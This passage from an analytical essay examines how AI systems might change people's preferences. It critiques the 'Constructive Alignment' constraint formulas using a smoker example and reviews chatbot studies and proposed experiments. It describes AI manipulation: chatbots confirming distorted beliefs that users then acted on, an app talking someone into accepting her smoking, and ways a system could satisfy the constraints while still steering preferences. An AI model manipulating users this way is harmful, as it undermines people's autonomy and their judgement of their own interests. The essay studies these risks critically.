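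Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could get around their proposal by first changing someone's meta-preferences and then changing her preferences with her full consent. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but a little false feedback shifted the desired attitudes of DeMarree's participants. A safer system would keep a dated record of what Nadia wanted before she began using it. She would need to be able to revise that record, or it would trap her as the therapy chatbot trapped its user.

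### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build limits of this kind into the definition of the AI's task. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Frankfurt's higher-order preferences belong to the identity layer. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but may use only policies that meet certain constraints, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences.

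One of them is *inner coherence*. Let τ be everything that happens to the person and the world from time 0 to time T. The constraint is

J_coh(τ) = Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh,

where the sum runs over all the steps. D_coh measures how much the layers of her preferences disagree about what to do at time t, given her situation and beliefs, sₜ. The factor γ, which is at most 1, can make distant conflicts count for less, and ε_coh is the most conflict the system may allow in total. In words, an AI must not leave someone too much at odds with herself for too long.

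Kanwal and Tran leave the measure of disagreement open but suggest several. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two layers would lead to the same choices and 1 when they would never lead to the same one. With invented figures for Nadia over ten evenings, and γ = 1:

| | Chance she smokes if her craving decides | Chance she smokes if her identity decides | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
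| Now | 90% | 10% | 5.3 |
| A treatment weakens her craving | 30% | 10% | 0.5 |
| An app persuades her that she is a smoker at heart | 90% | 90% | 0 |

If the limit is 1, both the treatment and the app satisfy the constraint, the app more fully. Kanwal and Tran write that systems should help people align their choices with their deeper commitments, so they would presumably object to the app. The formula doesn't include that preference, because it counts a conflict as resolved whichever layer changes.

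Another constraint, *reflective endorsement*, is

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is when she looks back on what happened from her final state, θ_T. It is high if she thinks some readily available alternative would have been better. ε_refl is the most regret the system may cause. This limit is meant to catch actions that please someone at the time but that she later regrets.

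This test is circular because the AI's influence also shapes the preferences used to judge it. Bob's conversion passes because he now believes the conspiracy theories and is glad the AI showed them to him. The app also passes if it makes Nadia happy to be a smoker. Idealised reflection is circular in the same way, but the final self there at least has better information, whereas θ_T is the person as they end up, who may be no better informed.

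Kanwal and Tran's other constraints would stop some of these cases. One forbids the system to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, which should rule out false conspiracy theories. Another limits how far and how fast her preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. A third requires the system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. But an app could still change Nadia's preferences slowly by telling her only true stories about contented smokers. A strict enough limit on movement would stop this, but it might also stop a treatment she had begged for, because it depends on how far her preferences move, not on whether she wanted them to. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction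 or discrimination.

They also say their constraints are "not uniquely correct" and reflect normative choices. They motivate the constraints with psychological research on how preferences form and change, but nobody has measured whether people hold these five meta-preferences, or how much conflict, regret or change people would tolerate. Someone entering a strict religious order may want a large, rapid change, and a novelist may value her inner conflict. Calling the limits "meta-preferences" attributes the theorists' wishes to such people.

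### What people accept before and after

There is little direct evidence about which changes people would accept from an AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, gives some evidence about how people feel afterwards. Some users adopted distorted beliefs that the AI had confirmed and acted on them by filing documents, moving house, ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most kept expressing the belief and showed no regret. Others sent partners messages that the AI had written, and later expressed regret in phrases such as "it wasn't me".

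People therefore seem more willing to disown words they recognise as someone else's than beliefs they have come to share, as we would expect if influencing people can lead them to approve of the influence. The evidence is limited, because the method could detect regret only when users told the chatbot about it. *Who's in Charge?* found no cases in which users had acted on distorted *value judgements*, and the changes it found concerned beliefs and actions more than preferences.

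A change of mind may also be an improvement. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. A system should give someone's recent answers more weight if she has reconsidered, but treat the differences as noise if her answers merely fluctuate. To tell which is happening, developers need to know what caused the change.

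Asking people in advance how an AI may change them is hard. Most people will agree that an AI should respect their autonomy, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people often endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. It suggests forcing them to make trade-offs. For example, smokers could choose between an open conversation that gives them a 30 percent chance of quitting and hidden messages that give them a higher chance. If a smoker chooses the hidden messages only once they offer a 60 percent chance, openness is worth 30 percentage points to her. Researchers could then vary who is responsible for the change, how fast it happens and whether she can reverse it.

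To compare people's views before and after a change, researchers would have to change something about them, preferably something harmless. Volunteers could agree to let a music service alter their tastes without knowing in which direction. Beforehand, they would say how they would feel about coming to love jazz and about coming to love country music. The service would then steer half of them, chosen at random, towards jazz and the other half towards country, while a control group would get no steering. If 80 percent of each group were glad of the change afterwards, including those who had said they would hate it, approval after the fact would be poor evidence that a change was right for that person. If the people who had wanted jazz were much gladder to get it than those who hadn't, their earlier wishes would be a useful guide. With about 350 people in each set being compared, the study would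 have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 70 percent approval.

The researchers should then show everyone exactly how the service had steered them and ask again. If someone approved of her new taste until she learned how she got it, she has a preference about how her preferences may change, and an AI could have found that out by asking her first.
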